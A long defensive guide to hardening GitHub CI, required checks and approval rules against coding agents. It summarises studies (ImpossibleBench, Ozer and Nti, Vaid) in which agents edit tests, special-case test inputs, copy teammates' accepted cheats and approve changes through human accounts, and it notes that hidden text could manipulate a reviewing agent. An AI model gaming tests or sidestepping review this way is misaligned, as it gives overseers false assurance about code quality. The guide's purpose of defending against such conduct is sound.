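The trigger determines which version of a workflow file GitHub uses. For `pull_request`, the usual trigger for tests, GitHub makes a trial merge of the branch into its target and runs the workflow file from that merge. An edit to the file therefore takes effect in its own pull request, before anyone has reviewed it. This helps people developing a workflow, but it also lets a pull request change the job that tests it.

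Some triggers instead use the workflow file from the default branch, which is normally main. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* gives the example of a workflow that runs when someone changes a branch protection rule. The `pull_request_target` trigger also does not use the pull request's version of the file, but its access to secrets makes it a poor choice for a job that runs untested code.

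*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) counted how often five coding agents edited CI configuration files, using a public dataset of their pull requests. These files appeared in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests (7.1%) and made up 7,817 of 711,923 file changes (1.1%). The abstract gives 3.25%, but that figure covers all YAML files, and only a third of those configured CI.

Workflow runs succeeded about equally often whether or not the pull request changed CI files (75.6% and 74.9%). Ghaleb concludes that agents' CI changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. But similar success rates don't show that a quality gate still works, because a workflow that has lost a test step will succeed at least as often as before. The study also doesn't separate edits that weakened a check from those that strengthened it.

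A team can protect the definition with owner review or with a required workflow. Owner review means naming a code owner for the whole `.github` folder. The token setting stops an agent from pushing workflow edits, and owner review also covers edits that arrive through a person's account. At Ghaleb's rate, a team with Bashi's 129 merges a week would have about nine such reviews a week. The owner can also ask for CI edits to go in a separate pull request. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) calls one that mixes them with application code a "dual-scope pull request". If the CI edit merges first, the application code has to pass a workflow that someone has already reviewed.

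A required workflow is stored where the agent can't edit it. According to GitHub's *Requiring workflows with Repository Rules is generally available* (2023), an organisation can require one workflow across many repositories and fix its version to a branch, a tag or a single commit. Mintlify's reference shows that the ruleset entry includes the workflow file's path and the repository that holds it. A workflow fixed to a commit stays the same until someone updates the rule, while one edit to a branch reaches every repository at once. GitHub released the feature for Enterprise Cloud customers, so smaller teams may have to rely on owner review. On GitLab, a project can load its CI configuration from a file in another project.

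Neither method is enough if the protected file calls an unprotected one. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the pull request's `package.json` lists under `test`. The workflow should run the test program directly, with its own settings, or the owner rule should cover `package.json` too. Running it directly is usually less work, because `package.json` also lists dependencies and changes often.

### Who may report the result

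A check's result can be a commit status from an outside service or a check run from a GitHub App such as GitHub Actions. If a check run and a commit status share a required name, GitHub requires both to pass, so a passing status can't override a failed test. But if the test job hasn't reported yet, a status set by any account with write permission could be the only result under that name.

Naming an expected source closes this gap. When someone adds a required check to a branch rule, GitHub lets them choose which app must report it. They should pick GitHub Actions or the CI service's own app instead of accepting any source. In a ruleset's configuration, `context` holds the check's name and `integration_id` identifies the app. If the result comes from elsewhere, the merge box shows a message such as `Required status check "build" was not set by the expected GitHub App`. Setting this up takes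 a few minutes. The main drawback is that if the team changes CI services, every pull request stays blocked until someone updates the rule.

Even when a check must come from GitHub Actions, any job with the right name can satisfy it, including one in a newly added workflow file, so the owner rule has to cover the whole workflows folder. Check runs that a job creates with its own token also carry the GitHub Actions identity, so jobs that run code from a pull request should have no write access to checks or statuses.

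### Which results count as passing

| What happened | What GitHub records | Effect on a required check |
|---|---|---|
| The job ran and passed | Success | Allows the merge |
| An app finished without a pass or a failure | Neutral | Allows the merge |
| A condition in the workflow skipped the job | Skipped, reported as success | Allows the merge |
| The job depends on another job that failed | Skipped | May allow the merge |
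| A path filter, branch filter or commit message skipped the whole workflow | Pending | Blocks the merge |
| The job failed, timed out or someone cancelled it | Failure, timed out or cancelled | Blocks the merge |
| No result arrived | Expected or pending | Blocks the merge; in a merge queue, counts as failed after a time limit |

Skipping a whole workflow therefore blocks the merge, but skipping one job inside it can allow the merge. CircleCI handles skipped jobs differently. Its *GitHub App Integration* announces that CircleCI no longer reports them to GitHub, so that required checks have to run and pass.

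Re-running a failed job produces a new result for the same commit, and the branch rule uses the latest one. GitHub tests the same trial merge again, so a re-run doesn't include changes made to main since the first run. A script that merges pull requests should read the latest run of each required check by name. This would have prevented Bashi's four merges with failed or missing tests. GitHub archives check results after 400 days, and a pull request that old has to run its required checks again.

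### A final job that fails unless every other job succeeded

Suppose the shop's workflow has four jobs. `lint` checks the code's style, `unit` tests individual functions, `build` assembles the shop, and `invoices` issues test invoices from the assembled shop, so it waits for `build`. The team requires `lint`, `unit` and `invoices` to pass, assuming that `invoices` can't pass without a working build. An agent's tax fix then breaks the checkout page.

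| Job | Outcome | Required? | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lint` | Success | Yes | Counts as passing |
| `unit` | Success | Yes | Counts as passing |
| `build` | Failure | No | None |
| `invoices` | Skipped, because `build` failed | Yes | Counts as passing |

GitHub could accept this merge although the shop doesn't build and no invoice test ran. Requiring `build` as well would fix this case, but someone would have to work out the right list again whenever the jobs changed. A final job can instead check all the others:

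```yaml
  gate:
    if: ${{ always() }}
    needs: [lint, unit, build, invoices]
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions: {}
    env:
      RESULTS: ${{ join(needs.*.result, ' ') }}
    steps:
      - run: |
          echo "Results: $RESULTS"
          for result in $RESULTS; do
            [ "$result" = "success" ] || exit 1
          done
```

The `needs` line makes `gate` wait for the four jobs and gives it their results. The `always()` condition makes `gate` run even if one of them fails. Otherwise, GitHub would skip it, and the skipped job could count as passing. The loop accepts only "success", so a skipped, cancelled or failed job makes `gate` fail. In the example, the loop reads two successes, a failure and a skip, so `gate` blocks the merge. The team can now make `gate` the only required check, with GitHub Actions as its source.

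The final job adds a few seconds to each run, and whoever adds a job has to list it in `needs`, or `gate` won't cover it. A step marked `continue-on-error` can fail without failing its job, so reviewers should question that setting wherever it appears. The workflow also shouldn't have a path filter, because a pull request outside the filter would wait forever for `gate`.

If `invoices` takes 20 minutes, the team may reasonably want to skip it for a change to the help pages, but `gate` would reject the skip. Instead, the job can start every time and check in its first step whether the slow tests are needed. If they aren't, the job ends in success without running them. The list of folders that trigger the slow tests is then part of the gate and needs the same protection. On GitLab, the team should leave the setting "Skipped pipelines are considered successful" off.

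### Experiments on agents' access to tests

Even when every job has run and passed, the result is only as reliable as the tests. ImpossibleBench, the 2025 experiment in which tests contradicted the written task, also compared three ways of controlling an agent's access to tests. Zhong and colleagues built it from 103 small programming problems and 349 real repairs to open-source projects. They made two versions of each task, one that changed a single expected value and one that added a test contradicting an existing test.

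GPT-5's 76% cheating rate was for the open-source repairs with one altered value. On the small problems altered the same way, it was only 2.9%.

Zhong and colleagues then compared writable, read-only and hidden tests on the open-source repairs. For the read-only condition, they restored the original tests before scoring. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It helped less with GPT-5, which also wrote code that recognised the test's input (special-casing) or redefined what "equal" meant. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, a loss that read-only tests avoided.

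Newer models seem to edit tests less and special-case more. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. In one task, a palindrome checker had to ignore punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents were free to report the conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. The instructions forbade editing the test file, and only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts did so. In the rest, the agent changed its solution to fit the bad test.

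*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran ImpossibleBench's small problems on Anthropic's newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. In every case the model cheated by writing code that special-cased the tests, and no edited tests remained afterwards. Ozer and Nti found a rate of zero for Sonnet, so neither figure predicts what it would do in a team's own repository.

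Read-only tests would therefore have stopped few of the cheats in the two 2026 studies. Both studies used small tasks, where a special case takes one line of code, and neither repeated the experiment on large projects. Read-only tests still prevent deletions like the one Zhang described, and they cause little inconvenience where tests rarely change.

Knowing the acceptance rule can also make agents more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments based on ImpossibleBench with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An agent can infer much the same rule from a required check. Ozer and Nti also told their agents that passing all the tests meant acceptance, which may have raised the cheating rates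 they measured.

They then added an instruction to prioritize the specification, leave any test that contradicts it failing, and explain the conflict. They found no cheating in 280 further attempts, even though the acceptance sentence was still there. They added this comparison after the main study, and the tasks were small, but the instruction takes almost no effort to include.

Vaid also found that cheats spread. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Merged code may influence later agents as the shared record did, so a team that finds a special case in main should remove it promptly and explain why in the commit message.

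### Owner review, read-only tests and hidden tests

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner review of test files | Deleted or weakened tests that the owner notices | Special cases in the product's code; edits the owner reads too quickly | A person's time on every change to the listed tests |
| Read-only tests | Any effect from edits to the listed tests | Special cases; behaviour that no test covers | An extra step whenever the intended behaviour changes |
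| Hidden tests | Special cases built around the visible tests | Faults that the hidden tests don't cover either | Harder repairs and a second set of tests to maintain |

Owner review suits most tests, because agents have good reasons to change them. A short list of paths keeps the work manageable:

```
/.github/            @shop/platform
/package.json        @shop/platform
/eslint.config.js    @shop/platform
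/vitest.config.ts    @shop/platform
/tests/acceptance/   @shop/billing
```

The last line covers a small set of acceptance tests for behaviour the shop must get right, such as tax, refunds and invoice totals. Agents can add and change tests elsewhere without involving the billing team.

The team can also make the acceptance tests read-only in effect, as Zhong and colleagues did. Before the tests run, the workflow replaces the pull request's copy with the one from main:

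```
git fetch --depth=1 origin main
git checkout FETCH_HEAD -- tests/acceptance
```

This restores changed and deleted tests without blocking the agent's push. But when the tax rules themselves change, someone has to merge the new test first. That test fails on main until someone merges the matching code, so the two changes have to merge close together.

Of the three, only hidden tests run the product on inputs the agent hasn't seen. If the visible test checks the tax on an £8.00 mug and the code hard-codes 1.60 for that price, a hidden test with an £8.50 mug exposes the shortcut. Hidden tests also revealed the false completion reports in Dhuri's experiment.

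The choice of hidden tests makes a large difference. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and found that these caught little that a language model couldn't detect by reading the code. In three cases, Claude Code passed every hidden test with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. In a few others, the agent hadn't cheated but its solution failed one hidden test. Gabor and colleagues count these as false alarms, but rejecting them at a merge gate would be correct, since the code had a fault or was too slow.

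Zhao and colleagues' combined-feature tests exposed much larger gaps, up to 100 percentage points on projects of more than 25,000 lines. Their hidden suites were also larger, averaging 93 tests per task against 59 visible ones. A team could start with about ten hidden tests, each following a customer through several features, such as a discounted order with a partial refund.

Hidden tests should be kept in a private repository that the agent can't read, and a protected workflow should fetch and run them. The product should run in a separate container from the test files, or the agent's code could read them. The test report should name the broken requirement without printing the test, because full logs would gradually reveal the whole suite. With so little information, the agent will take longer to fix an honest mistake, and sometimes a person will have to explain the failure.

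### Coverage thresholds and linter settings

Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Many teams fail a change if coverage drops below a threshold, usually set in a configuration file beside the code. If a change takes coverage from 80.1% to 79.6%, lowering the threshold from 80 to 79 makes the check pass without another test. Linter settings have the same weakness, because one edit can turn off the rule that the new code breaks.

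The protected workflow can supply these values or read the configuration from main. Owner review of the files also works, as in the list above. Neither approach catches exceptions inside the code, such as a comment that turns off the linter for one line or a marker that skips a test. A small job can count these exceptions and the tests that ran, then compare both counts with those on main. If there are more exceptions or fewer tests, the job fails until an owner approves the change. Owners need a quick way to approve legitimate test deletions.

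A coverage threshold for the whole project can also let an untested change through. If tests cover 8,500 of the shop's 10,000 lines and an agent adds 60 untested lines, coverage falls only from 85.0% to 84.5%. A threshold for changed lines would reject the change because the tests ran none of the new code.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) suggests that existing tests often don't run the code that agents change. Across 4,882 pull requests by five agents, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed Java lines but only 27.0% of the changed Python lines. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. When agents changed tests along with the code, coverage improved in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

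Test coverage is similar in people's pull requests. *Testing with Coding Agents* looked at pull requests that changed both tests and product code, and estimated that in a typical repository the tests covered 50.7% of the lines in the changed classes when agents had helped and 49.5% when people worked alone. A coverage threshold for changed lines should therefore apply to everyone. It should start low, because a high threshold encourages tests that run a line without checking what it does.

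### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. If 20 tests each fail at random once in 200 runs, nearly one full run in ten fails without a defect in the code. Stricter gates make this more disruptive because `gate` turns every such failure into a blocked merge. People then start ignoring failures or asking for the check to become optional.

Agents may respond similarly. Among the three models that cheated in the main part of Ozer and Nti's study, cheating rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. Zhong and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 33% to 38% on average, when agents could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed. The tests in both studies were wrong rather than flaky, and Ozer and Nti's result comes from an unplanned analysis. Still, an agent whose correct solution fails at random faces much the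 same pressure.

Automatic retries reduce the disruption but also hide real faults. If a fault appears in half of all runs, allowing one retry raises its chance of getting past the check from 50% to 75%. The team should therefore allow one retry, only for tests on a named list, and record each test that needed it.

A test that keeps failing at random should move to a separate job that `gate` doesn't require. The test's owner should make that change in a separate pull request that names a person responsible for the repair and a date for moving the test back. An agent can find the flaky test and propose the move, but it shouldn't skip the test in the pull request that the test is blocking.

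## Deciding whose approval counts

A GitHub approval records an account, a commit and a time. The reviewer can add a comment, but the merge rule doesn't depend on it, so Bashi's two conditional approvals counted as ordinary ones.

GitHub can't detect who is using an account, so 71 of Bashi's merges could rest on approvals that agents had submitted. It also can't detect whether anyone read the change. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review look identical in the event history. Giving agents their own accounts separates their approvals from people's, so the team can choose which accounts' approvals are enough, but no setting ensures that a reviewer reads carefully.

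### Settings for required approvals

If a rule requires one approval, any account with write permission can give it, except the account that opened the pull request. An agent that can push code usually has that permission. Four more settings narrow the rule.

"Require review from Code Owners" makes GitHub wait for an owner of the changed files. The shop can require a person for every file by starting its `CODEOWNERS` list with a line that matches everything:

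```
*                    @shop/developers
```

When several lines match a file, the last one applies, so the lines for workflows and acceptance tests go below this one. Every team on the list must contain only people. If someone adds an agent's account to `@shop/platform` so that it gets notifications, the agent can also approve workflow changes. Each team needs at least two members, because an owner can't approve their own pull request. GitHub reads the list from the branch the change will merge into, so a pull request can't change its own owners.

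The setting "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed" cancels an approval when the code changes. Agents often push again after a review to answer a comment or repair a test, and without this setting the old approval would cover code the reviewer never saw. Reviewers have to repeat reviews as a result, but telling the agent to collect its fixes into one push reduces the number of repeats.

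GitHub's "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push" setting requires an approval from someone other than whoever pushed last before a pull request can merge. Without it, a reviewer could push a correction to the agent's branch and then approve the result, and an agent could do the same on a colleague's pull request. The setting covers only the last push, so it works best with human code owners.

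The last setting controls who can dismiss a reviewer's objection. A reviewer with write permission who chooses "Request changes" blocks the merge until they approve or someone dismisses their review. According to Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, anyone with write access could dismiss such a review until rulesets gained a list of who may do so. The team should put two people and no agents on that list, so that a pull request doesn't get stuck when one of the two is on holiday.

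GitLab's merge request settings can prevent approval by the author and by anyone who added commits, which is stricter than GitHub's rule about the last push. They can also remove approvals when someone adds a commit. Required approvals and code-owner approval need a paid tier.

### One pull request and three accounts

Suppose Priya, a developer at the shop, asks an agent to fix the tax rounding. The agent opens a pull request from its own account. A second agent, which also has its own account and write permission, approves it, and so does Priya. All the tests pass. Each row below adds one condition to a rule that requires approval. The rule requires one approval unless the row gives another number.

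| Condition | Second agent's approval | Priya's approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counts | Counts | Can merge on either approval |
| Two approvals required | Counts | Counts | Can merge with one person involved |
| Code-owner review; Priya is an owner | Doesn't meet the owner rule | Meets it | Can merge |
| Code-owner review; Priya isn't an owner | Doesn't meet the owner rule | Doesn't meet it | Blocked |
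| Latest push needs another account's approval; the agent pushed last | Counts | Counts | Can merge on either approval |
| Latest push needs another account's approval; Priya pushed last | Counts | Doesn't meet the push rule | Can merge on the second agent's approval |
| Stale approvals dismissed; the agent pushes new code | Dismissed | Dismissed | Blocked until a new approval |
| Only named people may dismiss reviews; a colleague has requested changes | Counts | Counts | Blocked until the colleague approves or a named person dismisses the review |
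| Copilot opened the pull request at Priya's request | Counts | Doesn't count | Can merge on the second agent's approval |

In two of the rows, the rule ignores the person's approval but counts the agent's. Both rules are meant to ensure independent review, but neither requires the reviewer to be a person.

GitHub applies the last row's rule to Copilot's pull requests. When an agent runs under an account the team created, GitHub has no record of who assigned the task, so Priya's approval counts like any colleague's. She can judge well whether the change does what she asked, but if she forgot about refunds when she wrote the task, she may forget them again when she reviews the change.

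A team that wants a second person on every agent's change can give reviewing agents read access only. These agents can still comment, but their approvals no longer count. If the team also requires two approvals, two people must approve each change, at least one of whom didn't set the task.

If the second agent used a colleague's login instead of its own account, its approval would count as the colleague's in every row, including the rows about code owners.

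### How often people review agents' changes

Two studies of public repositories seem to conflict on how much control people keep, although both use the AIDev collection of pull requests. Chung and Hassan found that people's accounts made nearly all merges, but they define the "approver" as the account that merged the change, whether or not it had reviewed anything.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for reviews instead. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and 16% showed a person taking part. The two results are compatible if people usually press the merge button but often leave no review. Some may have read the code without commenting, which neither study could detect.

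Agents' authorship may not be the cause. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix the linting, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A person may give such an instruction after reading the change carefully or instead of doing so.

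Agents' pull requests seldom get independent review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a single person other than the author reviewed 4.6% of agents' pull requests and 18.7% of people's. Several people took part in reviewing another 20.8% of agents' pull requests and 29.3% of people's. Most often, the only person to examine an agent's work was the one who had invoked it.

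Private companies with protected branches may review more than this. Even so, a team considering automated approval should compare it with the reviews its people actually do, which may be much less thorough than its policy suggests.

### The case for a person's approval on every change

A reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the author. Suppose the shop must round tax once per invoice line, but the task says only "round per item". The agent rounds the tax on a single mug, multiplies by the quantity, and writes a test that expects that result. A second session of the same model may well read "item" the same way and approve the change. Someone on the billing team would know that tax must be rounded per line.

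Suppose 10 in every 100 changes have a serious fault and the reviewer normally catches 80% of faults. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the author's, two faults get through. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding that caused five of the faults, it misses those five and one of the others, so six get through. These numbers are invented, and it is unknown how often similar models make the same mistakes on a team's own code.

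*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives some evidence, from reviews of agent instruction files, that people and models notice different things. Completeness and factual correctness made up 24.6% of the concerns that people raised, but only 5.4% of those from AI reviewers. The AI reviewers commented far more on surface structure than people did, and almost never objected to rules that were unwarranted, out of date or made up. The difference may be smaller for code, which can be tested, unlike an instruction file. However, 18.9% of the human reviews were rubber stamps.

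People can also notice problems that tests miss. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites research in which agents' code had more redundancy and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) per change than people's code. The guide warns that such code is easy to approve because it looks clean. A colleague who knows the shop's code might recognise that the agent has written a new rounding function when two already exist.

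Finally, a team can ask a person months later why they approved a change, and an auditor or a court may want a named person to answer. Supporters of this position accept that it slows merging, but they think a team shouldn't change its product faster than its members can understand it.

### The case for automated approval of some changes

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that compulsory human review gives only the appearance of assurance once agents write the code. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error. A reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it because careful scrutiny would take too long. Agents keep producing more changes while reviewers' hours stay the same, so the queue grows and each review gets less time.

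A reviewing agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of each function, then run the tests itself, with the same effort at any hour. Monperrus would let agents sign off routine fixes, features and dependency updates. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where someone must be legally accountable.

In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each of Bashi's 129 weekly merges would take more than 32 hours a week, or nearly 11 hours for each of its three engineers. Automated reviewers can also catch cheating, as the one in Vaid's experiments usually did.

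Monperrus presents no new data and argues less convincingly for agents' ability to review code than for people's limits. The paper cites a Microsoft study's conclusion that code reviews "do not find bugs", then relies on work that rates AI comments as comparable to those of trained reviewers. If reviewers don't find bugs, comparable comments don't show that agents find deep faults. The benchmark results it cites measure how well agents repair problems already reported, which is a different skill from noticing unreported ones.

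Monperrus accepts that a model family may miss the kinds of faults it tends to write, and proposes using specialised security reviewers and requiring agreement among several different models. Monperrus also concedes that text hidden in a change could manipulate a reviewing agent into approving it, and that nobody has a complete defence. An automated approver therefore shouldn't be the only gate on code from strangers.

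### Copilot approvals and Claude Ship

GitHub and Anthropic both began to offer automated approval in autumn 2026. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes GitHub's feature, which entered public preview in September and is off by default. While it is off, Copilot only comments on whether a pull request looks ready. Once an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts as one of the required approvals, and new commits dismiss it as they would a person's.

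Enterprise or organisation owners can forbid Copilot's approvals everywhere. Repository administrators can limit them to certain file paths, such as the shop's help pages. If main requires one approval, no person has to approve changes to those paths once the feature is on. Before relying on a code-owner rule to keep a person involved elsewhere, the team should test on a scratch repository whether Copilot's approval satisfies it.

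Anthropic launched Claude Ship in November. It combines three agents, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Code Review looks for faults. PR Steward repairs failing checks, resolves merge conflicts and responds to comments, but can't approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals approves changes according to a policy the team writes in a repository file. When Anthropic introduced Code Review earlier in the year, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the tool would not approve changes because "that's still a human call".

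The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with the right policy and GitHub's auto-merge, a change can now reach main without human involvement. If Claude also wrote the change, one model family has written, repaired, reviewed and approved it, and shared blind spots would do the most harm in that case.

Copilot's path limits give the same result every time, but they treat a spelling correction and a rewritten function in the same file alike. A Claude Approvals policy can distinguish the two because it can describe changes in ordinary language, but a model then has to interpret those descriptions. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) reports that the policy can also state whether a change's author counts towards the required human approvals. The author shouldn't count when an agent's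 work goes through a person's account.

Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so an edit to it has no effect until it merges. A code owner should have to approve that edit, because AI reviewers did badly on this kind of written rule.

### Anthropic's risk tiers and its results

The team that builds Claude Code already merges some changes without human approval. @IT summarises Anthropic's account of the process, published on 15 October. A classifier reads each change and assigns a tier:

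| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch that can turn them off | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still require another person's approval when the tier doesn't, and some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Any unresolved finding from the bug or security review blocks the merge. Anthropic's staff use new features first, and the team can switch most of them off without a new release.

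Anthropic reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that these are the company's own figures and that nobody outside has checked them. They also come from a process that kept people involved in the riskier changes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company as calling Claude's review "one layer of a broader process".

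The figures are evidence against the fear that faster merging must raise the failure rate. But Anthropic doesn't break them down by tier, so they don't show how the changes that no person approved turned out. If merges exactly doubled and the share of merges reverted fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts rose by 20%. The share would also fall if agents split their work into smaller pull requests, or if engineers fixed faults with new changes instead of reverting the old ones. The team also tracks incidents, but the published claim covers only reverts.

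Automated review had its own problems. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and fixes in a night. About 59% of the places the AI reviewer kept flagging were in code that had been there since its first review. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%.

The team does not yet have a mechanism that automatically tightens approval requirements when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

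### Choosing a policy

Most teams should start by requiring a person's approval on every change to main and using automated reviewers for comments. If reviews then become hasty or the queue keeps growing, the team can allow automated approval for a few paths where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. For the shop, those could be the help pages and internal documentation. Changes to tests, workflows, the `CODEOWNERS` file, the approval policy, payments and login code should still require a person's approval.

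Claude Approvals has an observe-only mode, which Anthropic recommends for most customers at first. It reports which changes it would have approved while people continue to make the decisions, so the team can look for changes that it would have approved but a person rejected. This takes longer than it seems, because even if people find no serious fault in 100 changes that the tool would have approved, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The comparison also depends on people reading those changes properly, so it is better to assign them to named reviewers than to rely on approvals from the usual review queue.

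## Testing the setup and watching for changes to it

Sensible rules can still leave gaps. For example, a branch pattern may miss a release branch, or the agent may have access to an old login. The most direct way to find such gaps is to try the forbidden actions with the agent's own credential and see whether GitHub refuses them.

### An acceptance test in a scratch repository

A person should run this test, because the team needs the server's actual replies and not an agent's summary of them. The preparation has four steps:

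1. Create a scratch repository in the same organisation and give it the same rules. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, an administrator can import a ruleset from an exported JSON file. Copy any classic rules by hand, along with the workflows and the `CODEOWNERS` file. Confirm that the organisation's rulesets cover the new repository too.
2. Give the agent's existing app or token access to the scratch repository, with the permissions it has on the real one.
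3. Open a terminal in the environment where the agent runs, so that the test includes any other credentials within its reach.
4. Push a branch and open a pull request, both of which should work. An expired token would fail every later attempt and make the rules look sound.

Each attempt should break only one rule. If the pull request with the failing check also lacks an approval, GitHub will refuse the merge whether or not the check is required, so a colleague has to approve that pull request first.

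| Attempt with the agent's credential | Expected result | If GitHub allows it, inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Push a commit straight to main | Refusal: "Changes must be made through a pull request." | The pull request rule, its branch pattern and the bypass list |
| Force push to a branch that forbids it | Refusal that names the force-push rule | The force-push rule and its branch pattern |
| Merge an approved pull request whose `gate` check failed | Refusal that names `gate` | The list of required checks |
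| Report a passing result for `gate` | Permission error | The token's access to Commit statuses and Checks, and the check's expected source |
| Merge a pull request that passed `gate` but has no approval | Refusal that mentions the missing review | The required number of approvals |
| Approve the agent's own pull request | GitHub rejects the review | Which account opened the pull request, since the agent may be using two |
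| Approve a colleague's pull request | GitHub accepts the review but still blocks the merge | Code-owner review and the members of each owner team |
| Push to an approved pull request, then merge it | Refusal until someone approves again | The setting that dismisses stale approvals |
| Push an edit to a workflow file | Refusal | The token's access to Workflows |
| Rename a ruleset | Permission error | The token's Administration permission and the account's role |

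For the last attempt, the tester should create a spare ruleset that exists only in the scratch repository. An organisation-level ruleset also covers real repositories, so a successful edit would change their rules too.

The tester can also ask GitHub whether the agent's account may bypass a ruleset. GitHub (2023) added a field for this to its API, and the answer refers to whichever account makes the request:

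```
gh api repos/shop/scratch/rulesets/RULESET_ID --jq .current_user_can_bypass
```

An administrator should then open the scratch repository's Rule Insights page, which lists the actions GitHub checked against the repository's rulesets and marks each as a pass, a failure or a bypass. The details show which rule caused each refusal. They are needed to interpret a refused force push to main, because the pull request rule can refuse it even when the rule against force pushes is off.

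The scratch repository can also settle questions that the documentation leaves open. For instance, a reviewer might click the button that updates an agent's branch from main and then approve the pull request. A two-minute trial would show whether that approval counts under the rule that someone other than the pusher must approve the latest push. *Who Approved This?* did not test this, although the lead's account had made such updates before approving some of Bashi's 71 merges.

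Agents that run in CI need a separate test because the job token has different permissions. On GitLab, the tester can repeat most of the same attempts with the agent's project token, and should also confirm that the token's bot user still has only the Developer role.

### Auditing merges after the fact

The acceptance test shows how the rules behave on one day. To find merges that avoided them on other days, a team can check the records of every merge, as Manji did at Bashi. The algorithm in *Who Approved This?* needs only read access, and its steps are:

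1. Read when the pull request merged, which account opened it and which commit was its head. If the team squashes pull requests into a single commit when merging, the head is still the last commit of the pull request, not the new commit on main.
2. Find the approvals that other accounts submitted before the merge. Count only each reviewer's latest review, and ignore dismissed approvals.
3. Check that at least one of these approvals names the head commit, which GitHub stores in the review's `commit_id` field.
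4. Find every run of the required check on the head commit that started before the merge. The script has to request all attempts, because GitHub's API returns only the latest by default, and a later re-run could hide an earlier failure.
5. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded and finished before the merge.

A merge passes if it meets the conditions in steps 3 and 5. Otherwise the script records the reason, such as an approval for an earlier commit or a check that was still running.

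Two pull requests from 14 October show why the times matter. An agent merged seven pull requests, including #1344, through unprotected branches in under a minute, and #1337 later brought the combined change into main. All times are in UTC.

| | #1344 | #1337 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 17:16:56 | 18:06:44 |
| Approval | Named an older commit | Named the head commit, at 17:51:59 |
| First check on the head commit | Started at 17:27:29 | Ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 |
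| Approval condition | Fails | Passes |
| Check condition | Fails | Passes |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The check on #1344 started more than ten minutes after the merge and then passed, so a script that looked the next day for any approval and any passing check would have accepted this merge. On #1337, the approval came almost 15 minutes before the merge and the check finished 14 seconds before it. That check took only 25 seconds because by then Bashi's `test` was a final job, like `gate`, that started after the real test jobs finished.

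The audit takes about a thousand read-only API calls for 786 pull requests. At that rate, a weekly run over Bashi's 129 merges would need only about 165 calls. The script should use an app with read access to pull requests and checks, and run where no agent can edit the script or its results. Manji ran the audit only once, for the study, and recommends running it regularly and reporting results separately for each destination branch. A single rate for the whole repository could hide failures on unprotected branches.

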